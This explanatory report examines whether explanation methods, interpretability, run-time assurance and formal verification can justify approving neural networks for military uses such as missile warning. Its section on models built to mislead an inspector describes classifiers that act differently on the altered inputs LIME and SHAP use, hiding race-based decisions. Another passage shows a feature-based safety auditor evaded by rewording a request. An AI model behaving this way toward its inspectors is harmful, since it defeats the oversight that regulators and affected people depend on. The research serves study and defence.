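Attribution methods give each input a share of the credit for a model's output. SHAP, one of the most widely used explanation methods, does this by approximating Shapley values for models with many inputs. Integrated Gradients, another popular attribution method, adds up the model's sensitivity to each input along a path from a baseline, such as an all-black image, to the actual input.

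Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that such shares can reveal nothing about how a model would respond to a change. Their theorem covers every method that satisfies both completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the shares add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. Linearity means that if the model's output is a sum of separate effects, one for each input, then each input's share depends only on that input's effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both.

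Suppose a tester uses the attributions to decide whether a warning network's score depends on small changes in an object's speed. Sensitivity is how often the tester correctly reports a dependence, and specificity is how often the tester correctly reports that there is none. For any reasonably flexible type of model, including ordinary neural networks, the theorem gives a limit on the worst case:

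specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A tester who catches 80% of real dependences would therefore correctly identify at most 20% of the networks that have no such dependence. Someone who ignored the attributions and reported a dependence at random 80% of the time would do just as well.

The proof works because an attribution also reflects the model's behaviour at the baseline, which may be far from the case being explained. For any local behaviour and any attribution, there is a network that has both. Two networks can therefore respond in opposite ways to a rise in speed even though speed has the same attribution in both.

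This is a worst case, and it might not arise in networks trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on eight datasets of tables and images. They trained ten networks on each, changed one input at a time by up to a tenth of its range, and compared the effect with what the attributions had suggested. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing. Some simpler methods did better on simple tables, but on images every method was comparable to guessing.

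*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports that attribution can fail even for very simple functions when some inputs are correlated, as heat and speed would be for a real missile. It also proves that giving credit to groups of inputs can avoid the problem. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question and then running the model many times to answer it. The officer asked such a question: what would the alarm do without the heat signal? A rule based on this approach would require answers to specified questions, which is easier to check than a general duty to explain.

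### Saliency maps of a scrambled network

Even if a saliency map does not show how a model would respond to changes, it should at least depend on the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They erased what a trained image classifier had learned by replacing its weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. After each step they made a new map of the same picture and compared it with the original map. In a second test, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

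The tests covered several network designs, from small networks that read handwritten digits to Inception v3, a large network that classifies photographs. Two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produced nearly the same maps no matter how many layers were randomised. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of layers, although the map's underlying values had changed a great deal. The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture without using a trained model.

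An analyst who saw one of these outlines around a missile launcher would probably find it convincing, because people also recognise launchers by their shape. The outline would look just as convincing if the network were choosing its answers at random.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result of the randomisation test depends on the task. When images contained two objects and only one determined the correct label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. A regulator who made the test compulsory would therefore also have to specify the images. A method that passes may still not help users. Grad-CAM passed, but its maps did not help the online workers in the Georgia Tech study predict what a model would do.

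### Models built to mislead an inspector

All of these tests assume that nobody is trying to cheat. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) dropped that assumption in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. LIME and SHAP explain an output by running the model on altered copies of the input, and these copies often look unlike real data. Slack and colleagues built classifiers that behaved differently on real cases than on the altered copies.

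The experiments used three public datasets covering 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. The classifiers were designed to decide real cases entirely by race or, for the loans, by sex. The table shows how often the explanation ranked a harmless feature as most important instead.

| Dataset | LIME misled | SHAP misled |
|---|---|---|
| Florida defendants | 100% | 84% |
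| American communities | 100% | 100% |
| German loans | 91% | 85% |

The classifiers that misled LIME still made the discriminatory decision in every real case. Those that misled SHAP made it in 75% to 91% of cases, so misleading SHAP meant discriminating less often. SHAP was harder to fool when Slack and colleagues used two harmless features as decoys instead of one, but the decoys still replaced race as the top-ranked feature in 67% of the Florida cases and 71% of the communities.

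A supplier whose contract depended on a published explanation test would have a reason to build a model like this, and so would a state that expected foreign inspectors. Querying the model directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, is not a complete defence, because a model built to deceive could also detect unrealistic inputs. Inspectors can make cheating harder by using realistic inputs and keeping their methods secret. For example, classifiers designed to fool LIME did not fool SHAP. Researchers have also proposed technical defences, including *SHLIME* (2025). But arms control inspectors have to allow for deception, so they need tests that reveal more than honest mistakes.

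### Rudin's case for readable models

Because of problems like these, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that people should use models they can read for important decisions, rather than attach explanations to opaque ones.

The argument starts from the claim that "explanations must be wrong". An explanation that matched an opaque model completely could replace it, so any simpler explanation kept alongside the model must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user does not know which. Even if the outputs always agreed, the explanation might not be faithful, because it could reach the same answers from different information. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal record. Both are correlated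 with race in the data, so an explanation that uses race could copy the predictions quite well and wrongly suggest that the model uses race too. The decision tree that engineers distil from a warning network could mislead them in the same way, even on tracks where the two agree.

Rudin also calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability in DARPA's graph a myth. COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending, uses more than 130 factors. A machine-learning program produced three rules, based on age, sex and previous offences, that were about as accurate on data from Florida. In a project Rudin worked on to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Readable models helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved the predictions much more than switching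 algorithms did.

Rudin proposes a rule that would ban an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require developers to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. For missile warning, either version would be much more permissive than Saltini's moratorium, because a state could still use an opaque network that was clearly better. Both would also be easier to apply than a requirement to explain, since testers know how to compare two models' error rates. However, testers would still have trouble measuring very rare errors, and a supplier might not try very hard to build a good readable alternative.

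The usual reply is that Rudin's best examples come from tables of meaningful facts, and that readable models have much more trouble with raw sensor data. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision and that readability is harder to define there, but argues that designers can build some forms of readability into a vision model without losing accuracy. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes one such image classifier, whose saliency maps pass Adebayo's randomisation test.

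Another design, the concept bottleneck model, makes a network first estimate a set of named concepts and then base its answer only on those. A warning model might estimate "engine plume", "rising" and "several objects", and sound the alarm if all three were present. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, reports that these models often lose accuracy when the list of concepts leaves out something useful. Newer versions recover the accuracy by letting the answer also depend on information outside the named concepts, which people cannot interpret.

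A concept model also leaves the step from pixels to concepts unexplained. In 1983 such a system might have mistaken sunlit clouds for an engine plume, and its readable rule would then have turned that error into a false alarm. Rudin's argument is therefore strong for systems that combine a few processed signals, such as the final stage of a warning system, but much weaker for the networks that turn raw sensor data into those signals.

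### What researchers can read inside a network

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain opaque networks without replacing them, by working out which internal computations produce an output. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats this as a standard that saliency maps and written rationales cannot meet. Researchers must identify the parts of the network that cause an output and then test their explanation by altering those parts.

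The main obstacle is that most individual units respond to several unrelated things. To separate these, researchers often train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activity of one layer as a combination of a few patterns from a very large collection:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ + b

Here h is the layer's activity, each d is a learned pattern called a feature, each a is its strength, and b is a constant. Training pushes most of the a's to zero, so only a few features are active for any input. People or another AI model then label each feature by looking at what activates it. One well-known feature in a language model responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. If switching a feature off changes the output in the expected way, researchers have evidence that the network uses that feature.

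The clearest successes concern narrow behaviours of language models, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026). Researchers have found components, called induction heads, that let a model continue a repeated pattern. If "Stanislav Petrov" appears in a text and "Stanislav" appears again later, these components help the model predict "Petrov". Researchers have also traced how a model completes a sentence such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to". Some components detect that "John" appears twice, others suppress the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name, "Mary". By mid-2024 researchers could extract features from models with billions of weights, but a list of features is far from an explanation of how the whole model works.

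Barez and colleagues describe several open problems, which they do not regard as permanent barriers. An account of one mechanism may be correct and still miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. Some features that autoencoders find do not affect the output. Most methods for tracing a computation explain how a language model produced a single word or part of a word, and researchers still struggle to explain behaviour that develops over a long answer. Researchers who find a mechanism may still be unable to control the behaviour, because other parts of the network may compensate when they change it.

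Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested how stable features are by comparing the 20 most active ones before and after rewording a sentence. They used five small models that anyone can download (GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.2 1B and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model). In the most fragile case, replacing one word with a synonym left only about 8 or 9 of the 20 features in place in the worst layer, and a complete paraphrase left about 2. In one example, a sentence about growing a pathogen activated features related to germs, but after a small change in wording the main features were about workplace culture. A safety auditor who relied on the features would have stopped the original request and let the reworded one through.

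Some of the instability comes from the models themselves. GPT-2 changed its prediction of the next word after 21% of the single-word replacements, so a faithful set of features should sometimes change too. Ladner and Althoff also measured the gap between the autoencoder and the layer it represents, and proved upper limits on that gap for whole ranges of similar inputs. These are the first formal guarantees of this kind for large language models. They reduced the proven limit by about 90% by retraining GPT-2's autoencoder with the guarantee in mind. Even so, they could prove that a feature would survive rewording for only 2 or 3 of the top 20, and the method cannot yet handle a whole model at once.

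An official deciding whether to approve a military model needs evidence that it lacks a given capability, or that it will stay safe on inputs unlike those in the tests, such as those a crisis produces. This evidence is the hardest for explainability research to provide, and Barez and colleagues think it is where researchers most need mechanistic methods. For now the methods can reveal particular faults, which is useful, but failing to find a fault is weak evidence that the model has none. Most of the recent work also concerns language models, and Barez and colleagues list transferring its methods to other designs as an open problem. A network that reads infrared images might need new tools.

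A compromise between this research and Rudin's position is to train networks whose structure is easier to trace, for instance by forcing most of their weights to zero. According to Barez and colleagues, this reduces accuracy, but making the network larger can restore it.

### How people respond to explanations

A faithful explanation can still lead people to make worse decisions. People over-rely on an AI system when they accept its wrong advice, and under-rely on it when they reject its correct advice. The goal is to avoid both, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls appropriate reliance. This is much the same as the appropriate trust that DARPA's psychologists wanted to measure. An explanation that makes people accept all advice more readily does not meet this goal, however accurate it is.

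In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with help from an AI system that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some saw only the combined advice, while others also saw what the system concluded from each source. Some received written explanations as well. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two sources agreed, which made agreement useless as a sign of accuracy.

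People still treated agreement between the photographs and the specifications as a sign of accuracy. When they could see that the two agreed, they followed the advice more often, including when it was wrong, but seeing them disagree did not change their decisions. Agreement between independent sensors is much better evidence, but an officer might be equally impressed by agreement between two networks trained on the same flawed simulation.

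The written explanations improved people's accuracy, but mainly by making them follow the advice more often. A calculation with invented numbers shows why this can be misleading. Suppose people choose between two answers, follow the advice 60% of the time, and cannot tell when it is right. If the advice is right in 75% of cases, they will be right 55% of the time. If an explanation persuades them to follow it 80% of the time, that rises to 65%, so the explanation seems to help. Now suppose the advice is a missile alarm, and only one alarm in 1,000 is real. Following it 80% of the time instead of 60% would reduce the share of correct judgements from about 40% to about 20%. A study in which the AI is usually right therefore cannot show that an explanation is safe to use with rare events.

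Other experiments have found larger effects. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people made a choice and then saw the AI's suggestion with an explanation. When their first choice was right and the AI was wrong, people with no experience of AI switched to the wrong answer 73.3% of the time after reading a text explanation. People with experience switched 36.9% of the time after a text explanation, but 59% of the time after a bar chart. No format was best for everyone, which is a problem for a military that wants to give every crew the same display.

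Expertise only partly protects people from following wrong AI advice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with the public on decisions about teaching. When the AI gave a wrong answer without an explanation, tutors also answered wrongly 66% of the time, and the public about 76%. People who received no AI suggestions made significantly fewer of these mistakes.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found across five experiments that access to AI advice almost eliminated participants' willingness to withhold judgement, even though the advice was usually wrong. When accuracy was not rewarded, participants with AI advice answered more questions than those without it but got fewer right. Paying for accuracy reduced the problem but did not remove it. This matters in a warning centre, where an officer's most valuable report may be that they do not know yet.

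Some of the evidence is positive. Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations showing each feature's importance led people to accept more correct advice without making them worse at rejecting incorrect advice. They also cite a combined analysis of earlier studies, which found that AI advice improved people's performance but that explanations added nothing. A different analysis of 106 experiments found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Few of these participants had the training or responsibility of a military officer, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to military use.

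Designers can also change the purpose of explanations, most of which give reasons to accept the AI's answer. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites several studies in which reasons why the AI might be wrong reduced over-reliance more than supporting reasons did. *Show me the evidence* (2026) distinguishes helping users to understand the AI from encouraging them to examine the evidence themselves. The second seems better suited to a warning centre. Mishra and colleagues note earlier findings that people rely on AI more sensibly when they can check its claims independently. An explanation such as "this alarm is based on heat alone, and radar shows nothing" would point an officer to something they could check. Methods that force people to think before they accept advice also reduce over-reliance, but they take more effort, and a missile crew has little time.

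### Attempts to set a measurable standard

Existing research offers limited help to a government that wants to set a pass mark for explanations. In *Putting Explainable AI to the Test* (2025), CSET reviewed how researchers evaluate explanations in recommendation systems, which suggest films or products. It found five approaches: case studies, comparisons with other systems, adjustments to a model's settings, surveys, and tests in operation. Researchers checked whether a system met its own specifications much more often than whether it worked as intended in the real world. They also did not clearly separate explainability from interpretability. CSET warns that its findings may not apply to other fields, but the same gap in testing would be serious in a military system. A contractor could prove that the software displays a correct Shapley value for every alarm and never find out that officers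 misunderstand those values.

Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found a similar gap across the field. Of 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI, only 128 (0.7%) reported a study with people. The team found candidates by keyword search and may have missed some, and a purely mathematical paper may not need human subjects. Even so, the figure is far below the 30% to 40% Suh had expected, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Study finds explainable AI often isn't tested on humans*.

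Hoffman and colleagues, the psychologists in DARPA's programme, wrote a questionnaire that measures only how satisfying an explanation is. They asked 35 practitioners whether each question belonged in it. Then eight people used it to rate good and deliberately bad explanations of everyday technology, such as cruise control. The bad explanations, which were thin and contained irrelevant details and some errors, scored 30 on average, against 42.75 for the good ones. With so few raters, the difference was only marginally significant.

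Hoffman and colleagues also argue that whether a statement is an explanation depends on what the user already knows and is trying to do, and is not a property of the statement itself. If this is right, nobody can certify a model as explainable in general. A certificate would have to name the user, the decision and the conditions, as in "a trained watch officer can identify 95% of simulated false alarms within two minutes". Testers could measure that, but the result would depend on which false alarms they had thought to simulate. They would also need a separate test of the model to show whether the explanation was faithful.

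Tran doubts that regulators should aim for explanations at all, and would rather they rely on certification, audits and disclosure. Tran compares this to how regulators approve medicines without a full account of why they work, based on clinical trials, staged approval and monitoring after release. This model is reasonable for systems that engineers can test many times in realistic conditions, such as software that helps land an aircraft. It is much less convincing for nuclear warning, because nobody can run a trial with real attacks and monitoring after release could reveal a fault too late.

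## Neural networks cleared to fly without being explained

Tran would prefer approval based on trials to a demand for explanations, and aviation already has a precedent for this. The US Air Force has let learned programs fly a fighter jet on the basis of trials, although Wood considers such AI pilots almost certain to be opaque in some of their decisions. For ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, researchers proved mathematically how small neural networks would respond in certain encounters. If trials or proofs can replace an explanation, a rule that requires explanations could exclude systems that are safe to use.

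### A fighter jet with a learned pilot

The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force's Test Pilot School in California has used for more than two decades to test ways of controlling an aircraft. Engineers upgraded its computers in 2022 so that it could run machine-learning models. Airman Magazine's *The AI Test Force* explains that learned programs are appealing because older, rule-based ones need a predictable environment in which experts can write clear rules, and air combat is rarely predictable.

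Programs trained by machine learning first flew the X-62A in December 2022, under DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme. In September 2023 the aircraft spent two weeks in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. According to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI flown fighter jet* (2024), the X-62A began some of the fights at a disadvantage, and the two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at speeds of up to 1,200 miles per hour. An aircraft at that speed covers 2,000 feet in just over a second, so nobody on board would have had time to read even a one-line explanation of the program's next move.

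*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) gives two reasons why machine learning had long been off limits in aviation: the high risk and the lack of independent control. The team dealt with the second by surrounding the learned program with safeguards that did not depend on it. Safety pilots sat in the cockpit and could disengage the program at any time. A separate system of "safety trips" monitored more than 200 limits on the aircraft. The Air Current reports that this system dated from the late 1990s and that engineers left it unchanged when they added machine learning. The team therefore did not have to rely on new code to catch errors in the learned program. The Air Current also reports that the conditions in which the AI had control were tightly constrained.

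The team also approached the dangerous manoeuvres gradually. On the first flights, the opponents and the weapons existed only in software. DARPA's programme manager, Ryan Hefron, said that these flights had no major problems but differed in some ways from the simulations (DARPA, 2023). In 2023 the X-62A flew defensively against the crewed jet before it tried nose-to-nose attacks.

Engineers made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software between flights over a series of 21 test flights. They could also replace one control program with another in minutes, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory, and pilots sometimes tested programs from two projects within hours of each other.

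The safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights, which is encouraging but weak evidence of reliability. Even if all 21 flights had passed without a dangerous error, the true rate of such errors could be as high as about 13% of flights, at 95% confidence. The software changes weaken the evidence further, because the flights did not all test the same program. The best justification for the flights was that a pilot or the older safety system could probably have dealt with an error before it did harm.

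### How run-time assurance works

Engineers call this kind of automatic supervision run-time assurance. The supervising software calculates only whether the aircraft could still get back to safety, regardless of the reasons for a command.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a recent version called Guardrails. Engineers give it a simplified model of how the aircraft moves, a set of limits (such as a minimum altitude or a boundary on the map) and a backup manoeuvre, which in this case is a level 180-degree turn. During flight, the software repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began the backup manoeuvre now. It finds the smallest safety margin along that path, h, and uses it to mix two commands:

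command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−βh)

If h is zero or less, λ is 1. The constant β determines how early the backup starts taking over. Suppose engineers measure the margin in seconds and set β to 0.5. With a margin of ten seconds, the backup supplies less than 1% of the command and the pilot barely notices it. At two seconds it supplies 37%, and at zero it has full control.

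The "pilot" in this formula can be a person or a neural network. If the model of the aircraft is accurate, the mathematics guarantees that the aircraft stays within its limits whatever the pilot commands.

In September 2024 the researchers tried Guardrails on the X-62A in 14 tests over five flights. A human pilot tried to break the limits, including a ceiling of 22,700 feet and a floor of 18,700 feet, and Guardrails kept the aircraft between those altitudes. The flights did not test Guardrails with a learned program in control. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a related method that researchers combined with a neural network in a simulation of the X-62A, but that network only had to hold a given altitude, heading and speed.

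The guarantee also depends on how accurately the model describes the aircraft. Singletary and colleagues' model treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind. In a test of g-forces, the aircraft briefly exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g because it took a moment to respond to commands. That did no harm, but designers have to leave a margin for such errors.

Run-time assurance could prevent some of the accidents that worry supporters of a restriction. In Puscas's scenario, a surveillance drone strays across a border after its vision system fails. Supervising software with a programmed boundary would turn the drone back regardless of the vision network's output, unless an enemy had jammed or faked the drone's satellite navigation. Run-time assurance would not prevent an attack on the wrong aircraft, because no instrument can identify a radar contact as a bomber or an airliner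 as easily as an altimeter measures altitude. A monitor that could reliably tell them apart could do the target recognition itself.

### From dogfights to real sensors

The dogfights left out much of what makes combat difficult. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper by an Air Force test pilot, notes that the X-62A's learned programs received no data from real-world sensors, and that the aircraft did not face contested environments or uncooperative adversaries. Real opponents would try to make the program misinterpret its sensor data, which matters for Wood's view that opaque pilots are unobjectionable in dogfights.

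The Air Force has since closed one of these gaps. In April 2026, a learned program on the X-62A used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept a T-38 jet. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. That month, the Test Pilot School also tested stricter safety rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. Neither announcement mentions any attempt by the T-38 to deceive the sensor.

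DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI program was also flying a converted F-16 from the standard fleet, at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. A pilot sits in the cockpit and can switch between AI and human control. James Valpiani, the DARPA programme's manager, said "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI would perform in a real war and how far people could trust it. Clearance to fly a test aircraft with a pilot on board is a much smaller step than approval of an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09.

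### Proving what a network will do

Unlike a flight test, which shows what a network did on one occasion, a mathematical proof can cover every input in a range. ACAS Xu, a system that advises an uncrewed aircraft whether to turn to avoid another one, shows what such a proof takes. Its developers worked out the best advice in advance and stored it in a table of more than two gigabytes. The size was a concern because certified aircraft equipment has limited memory, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to replace the table. The networks needed less than three megabytes.

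Developers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued that this was not enough for the networks. Distances and speeds vary continuously, so an input that produces dangerous advice could lie between two tested inputs.

Each network has 300 units and takes five inputs, which are the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the intruder's heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five options: "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right. The system advises the option with the lowest score. It chooses among the 45 networks based on its previous advice and the time until the two aircraft are at a similar height.

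The proof method, Reluplex, uses the fact that each unit is either "off", with an output of zero, or "on", passing its sum through unchanged. Once a computer has fixed which units are on, the rest of the network is ordinary linear arithmetic, which it can solve quickly. But 300 units have about 10⁹⁰ possible combinations of on and off, so the method has to rule out most of them without checking each one.

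An invented network with two units shows how. It reads only the distance d to the intruder, in kilometres, and gives "clear of conflict" this score:

score = max(0, 3 − d) − max(0, 1 − d)

Suppose engineers want to prove that the score is never below 1 when the intruder is within two kilometres. The computer searches for a counterexample, a distance d between 0 and 2 that gives a score below 1. In this range 3 − d is always positive, so the first unit is always on and the computer can skip the cases where it is off. If the second unit is on, the score is (3 − d) − (1 − d), which is always 2. If the second unit is off, the score is 3 − d, which is below 1 only when d is more than 2. There is no counterexample, so the property holds for every distance in the range, including those nobody tested.

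Among other properties, Katz and colleagues proved that the network never advises "clear of conflict" in a particular kind of head-on encounter. The intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within about three and a half degrees of straight ahead, and flying almost directly towards the aircraft. The aircraft is travelling at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more.

Reluplex searched for any combination of the five inputs, within those ranges, that would give "clear of conflict" the lowest score. It found none in any of the 42 networks to which the property applied. The other three networks cover cases where the last advice was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft are at least a minute from reaching a similar height. The search took just under eight hours and split units into "on" and "off" cases 52,080 times.

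The proof did not require anyone to explain the networks, and no number of flight tests could have replaced it. But the property it established is modest. At those speeds, the two aircraft would reach each other in less than a second, so a network that advised "clear of conflict" at that point would be badly broken. The proof rules out that failure, but it does not show whether the network advised a turn early enough to help.

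### What nobody proved about ACAS Xu

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, with mixed results:

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| "Clear of conflict" keeps a good score when the intruder is distant and much slower | Proved for 41 networks, no answer in time for 4 |
| "Clear of conflict" is never the worst option in the same conditions | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 |
| The network never advises a strong turn when the aircraft are far apart in height | No answer in time |
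| After "weak left", with the aircraft far apart in height, the network repeats that advice or gives the all-clear | False |
| The other six, including the head-on encounter | Proved for every network tested |

The false result for "weak left" was useful because the method produced a specific input on which the network disagreed with the original table, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. For the 35 failures, they instead decided that the behaviour was acceptable after all, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, which can make "clear of conflict" the worst option even for a distant intruder. They may be right, but a regulator would need a rule about who can change a requirement after a network has failed it.

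The ten properties did not include a guarantee that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision. Proving that would require a model of how both aircraft move, and Katz and colleagues left this for later work. The proofs also assume that the sensor readings are correct. The program rounded its numbers to save time, and although the researchers monitored the rounding errors, they could not guarantee that these never affected a result.

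Verification has since advanced, but it is still far from covering the largest models. Before Reluplex, specialised tools could handle only 10 to 20 hidden units. Later tools can check much larger image classifiers, mostly to establish whether small changes to a particular picture would alter the answer. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts the method to convolutional networks, which are often used for images, and still cites ACAS Xu as a sign of the method's potential for real-world networks. The guarantees that Ladner and Althoff proved for language models cannot yet cover a whole model at once. No known method is fast in every case, and the worst cases become much harder as networks grow.

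Specifying what to prove may be even harder for military use. The inputs to ACAS Xu are distances, angles and speeds, so engineers can define "straight ahead" exactly, but nobody can write down which combinations of a million pixel values show a missile's engine plume. Like Rudin's readable models, proofs therefore suit the final stage of a warning system, which combines a few processed signals. Engineers might prove, for example, that a network at this stage never raises an alarm on heat alone, but they could not prove in the same way that the network before it had recognised the heat correctly.

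No aviation authority appears to have certified the ACAS Xu networks for use. Katz and colleagues worked on an early prototype, and they considered proofs of this kind necessary for certification but did not suggest they would be sufficient.

### The case for familiarity

In a 2024 article, Wood argues more generally for accepting opaque systems, because explanations mainly help designers and troubleshooters, while soldiers need predictability. If a weapon operates without supervision, nobody is there to read an explanation during the mission. If someone does supervise it, Wood thinks long practice with that particular system is more useful than an explanation.

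The model for this is a combat dog and its handler. Wood can distinguish six kinds of sniffing by his pet Labrador, Buddy, from idle interest to certainty that food is nearby, when Buddy must go on the lead. A stranger would notice only that the dog was sniffing, and written instructions would not help much, because "faster and more frantic" means little to someone who does not know how Buddy normally sniffs. An animal psychologist may know more than Wood about why dogs behave as they do but still be worse at predicting what Buddy will do.

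Wood's military example is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. The crew had mistaken it for an F-14 fighter. Wood argues that a fully explainable combat system would not have prevented the disaster, because it came from failures of teamwork and communication. The case supports the claim that explainability is not enough, but it offers little evidence about whether a crew can do without explainability when the system is opaque.

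In the 2026 paper, Wood develops the comparison into a "humans-as-handlers" approach that covers a system's whole life. The future handler takes part in the system's training, learns what data it has seen, watches it make mistakes and tries to trick or break it. In the field, the handler decides whether conditions are suitable and is responsible for the result. Afterwards, the handler helps the technicians find out what went wrong and has a say in any retraining. Under this approach, an armed force could not simply buy a finished system and give it to a soldier, any more than it could with a trained dog.

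Wood accepts that the comparison has limits. A fault in one AI system can spread to many machines on the same network, whereas a dog's fear is confined to one animal. A handler also has to look for different signs, because dogs make mistakes out of fear or excitement, while an AI system can fail because of poor or poisoned data or electronic interference. Soldiers may also become too attached to their machines. One ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to rescue a bomb-disposal robot. Wood suggests pairing handlers with the software and loading it into a vehicle just before a mission, so that the handlers can treat the vehicle as expendable.

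The later paper is also somewhat more favourable to explanations. Wood accepts that they could help a handler who already knows the system well, but they might also create a false sense of security. Wood thinks only experiments with real teams can show whether they help.

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, add that good judgement cannot be reduced to rules, so armed forces should train it directly. They also show why the human's role matters. If an opaque program flags an unarmed person as a threat, someone who checks the video can prevent an attack, but if the program controls an autonomous weapon that is out of contact, there may be nobody who can stop it.

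Software updates are a problem for the whole approach because they can change an AI system much more abruptly than a dog changes. The X-62A's engineers changed thousands of lines of code per flight. Wood and Rebera acknowledge that developers may retrain a system within weeks or months, before anyone has finished reviewing the previous version. Including handlers in the retraining helps if it happens once a year, but it would help much less if the Pentagon met its aim of giving users new commercial models within 30 days of their release.

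### Where practice runs out

Familiarity is least useful for rare failures. If a handler uses a system ten times a day for 500 working days and never sees a particular failure in those 5,000 uses, the handler can be 95% confident that it happens less than about once in 1,700 uses. That may be good enough for a drone that searches buildings. The missile-warning network in the earlier example raised a false alarm once in 100,000 checks, and even that was too often. A handler who watched 5,000 of those checks would have a 95% chance of never seeing a false alarm and so never learning what one looks like.

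A simulator could produce as many false alarms as the handler wanted, but the handler would be learning how the network fails in the simulator. DARPA's team found differences between simulation and flight even for an F-16, whose behaviour engineers know extremely well. The team could find them because it could fly the real aircraft, but nobody can compare a simulated nuclear attack with a real one.

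Adversaries who adapt can make past experience with a system misleading. Unlike a dog, a drone's software can be copied, so an enemy who captures the drone or steals the software can try millions of inputs in private, find a few that fool it and save them for when they matter most. The handler may have no warning, since the stickers that made software misread a stop sign as a speed-limit sign would not have looked alarming to a person. Wood's advice that handlers should try to break their own systems is good, but they will find only the weaknesses they think to look for.

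Proofs offer better protection here, within narrow limits. Katz and colleagues proved that, for some individual inputs to an ACAS Xu network, no small change to the input would alter the advice. They could prove something similar for all inputs at once only with small networks.

In nuclear warning, failures are rare, the adversary is capable and officers have no real attacks to practise on. The safeguards that made the X-62A acceptable are also hard to reproduce. Run-time assurance needs a backup, such as a level turn, that is safe whenever the supervising software switches to it. The closest equivalent in nuclear warning is to wait for other evidence, which may not seem safe to a state that expects to lose its missiles on the ground.

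Wood was writing mainly about weapons soldiers can train with, and did not claim the approach would work for nuclear warning. According to the 2026 paper, people who really know a system also know they cannot be sure how it will behave in new surroundings. By that standard, a conscientious handler in a warning centre could describe how the network behaves on quiet nights and in exercises, but could not vouch for its first report of a real attack.

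## How explanation research could change which algorithms are approved

Explanation research could one day let someone vouch for a neural network in conditions nobody has practised for. It will change what armed forces use only if the officials who approve systems accept the results as evidence.

### From a research result to an approval

Suppose a navy bars unexplained networks from its ships' threat-warning systems, which alert the crew to incoming missiles and aircraft. Researchers develop a method for finding what such a network relies on. Engineers apply it to one network and conclude that its threat score depends mainly on how fast an object is approaching and how low it is flying. To check this, they alter recorded tracks and predict how the score will change, and 97% of their predictions are right. A reviewer decides the explanation is good enough for alerting a crew but not for firing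 automatically, so the navy approves the network only for alerts.

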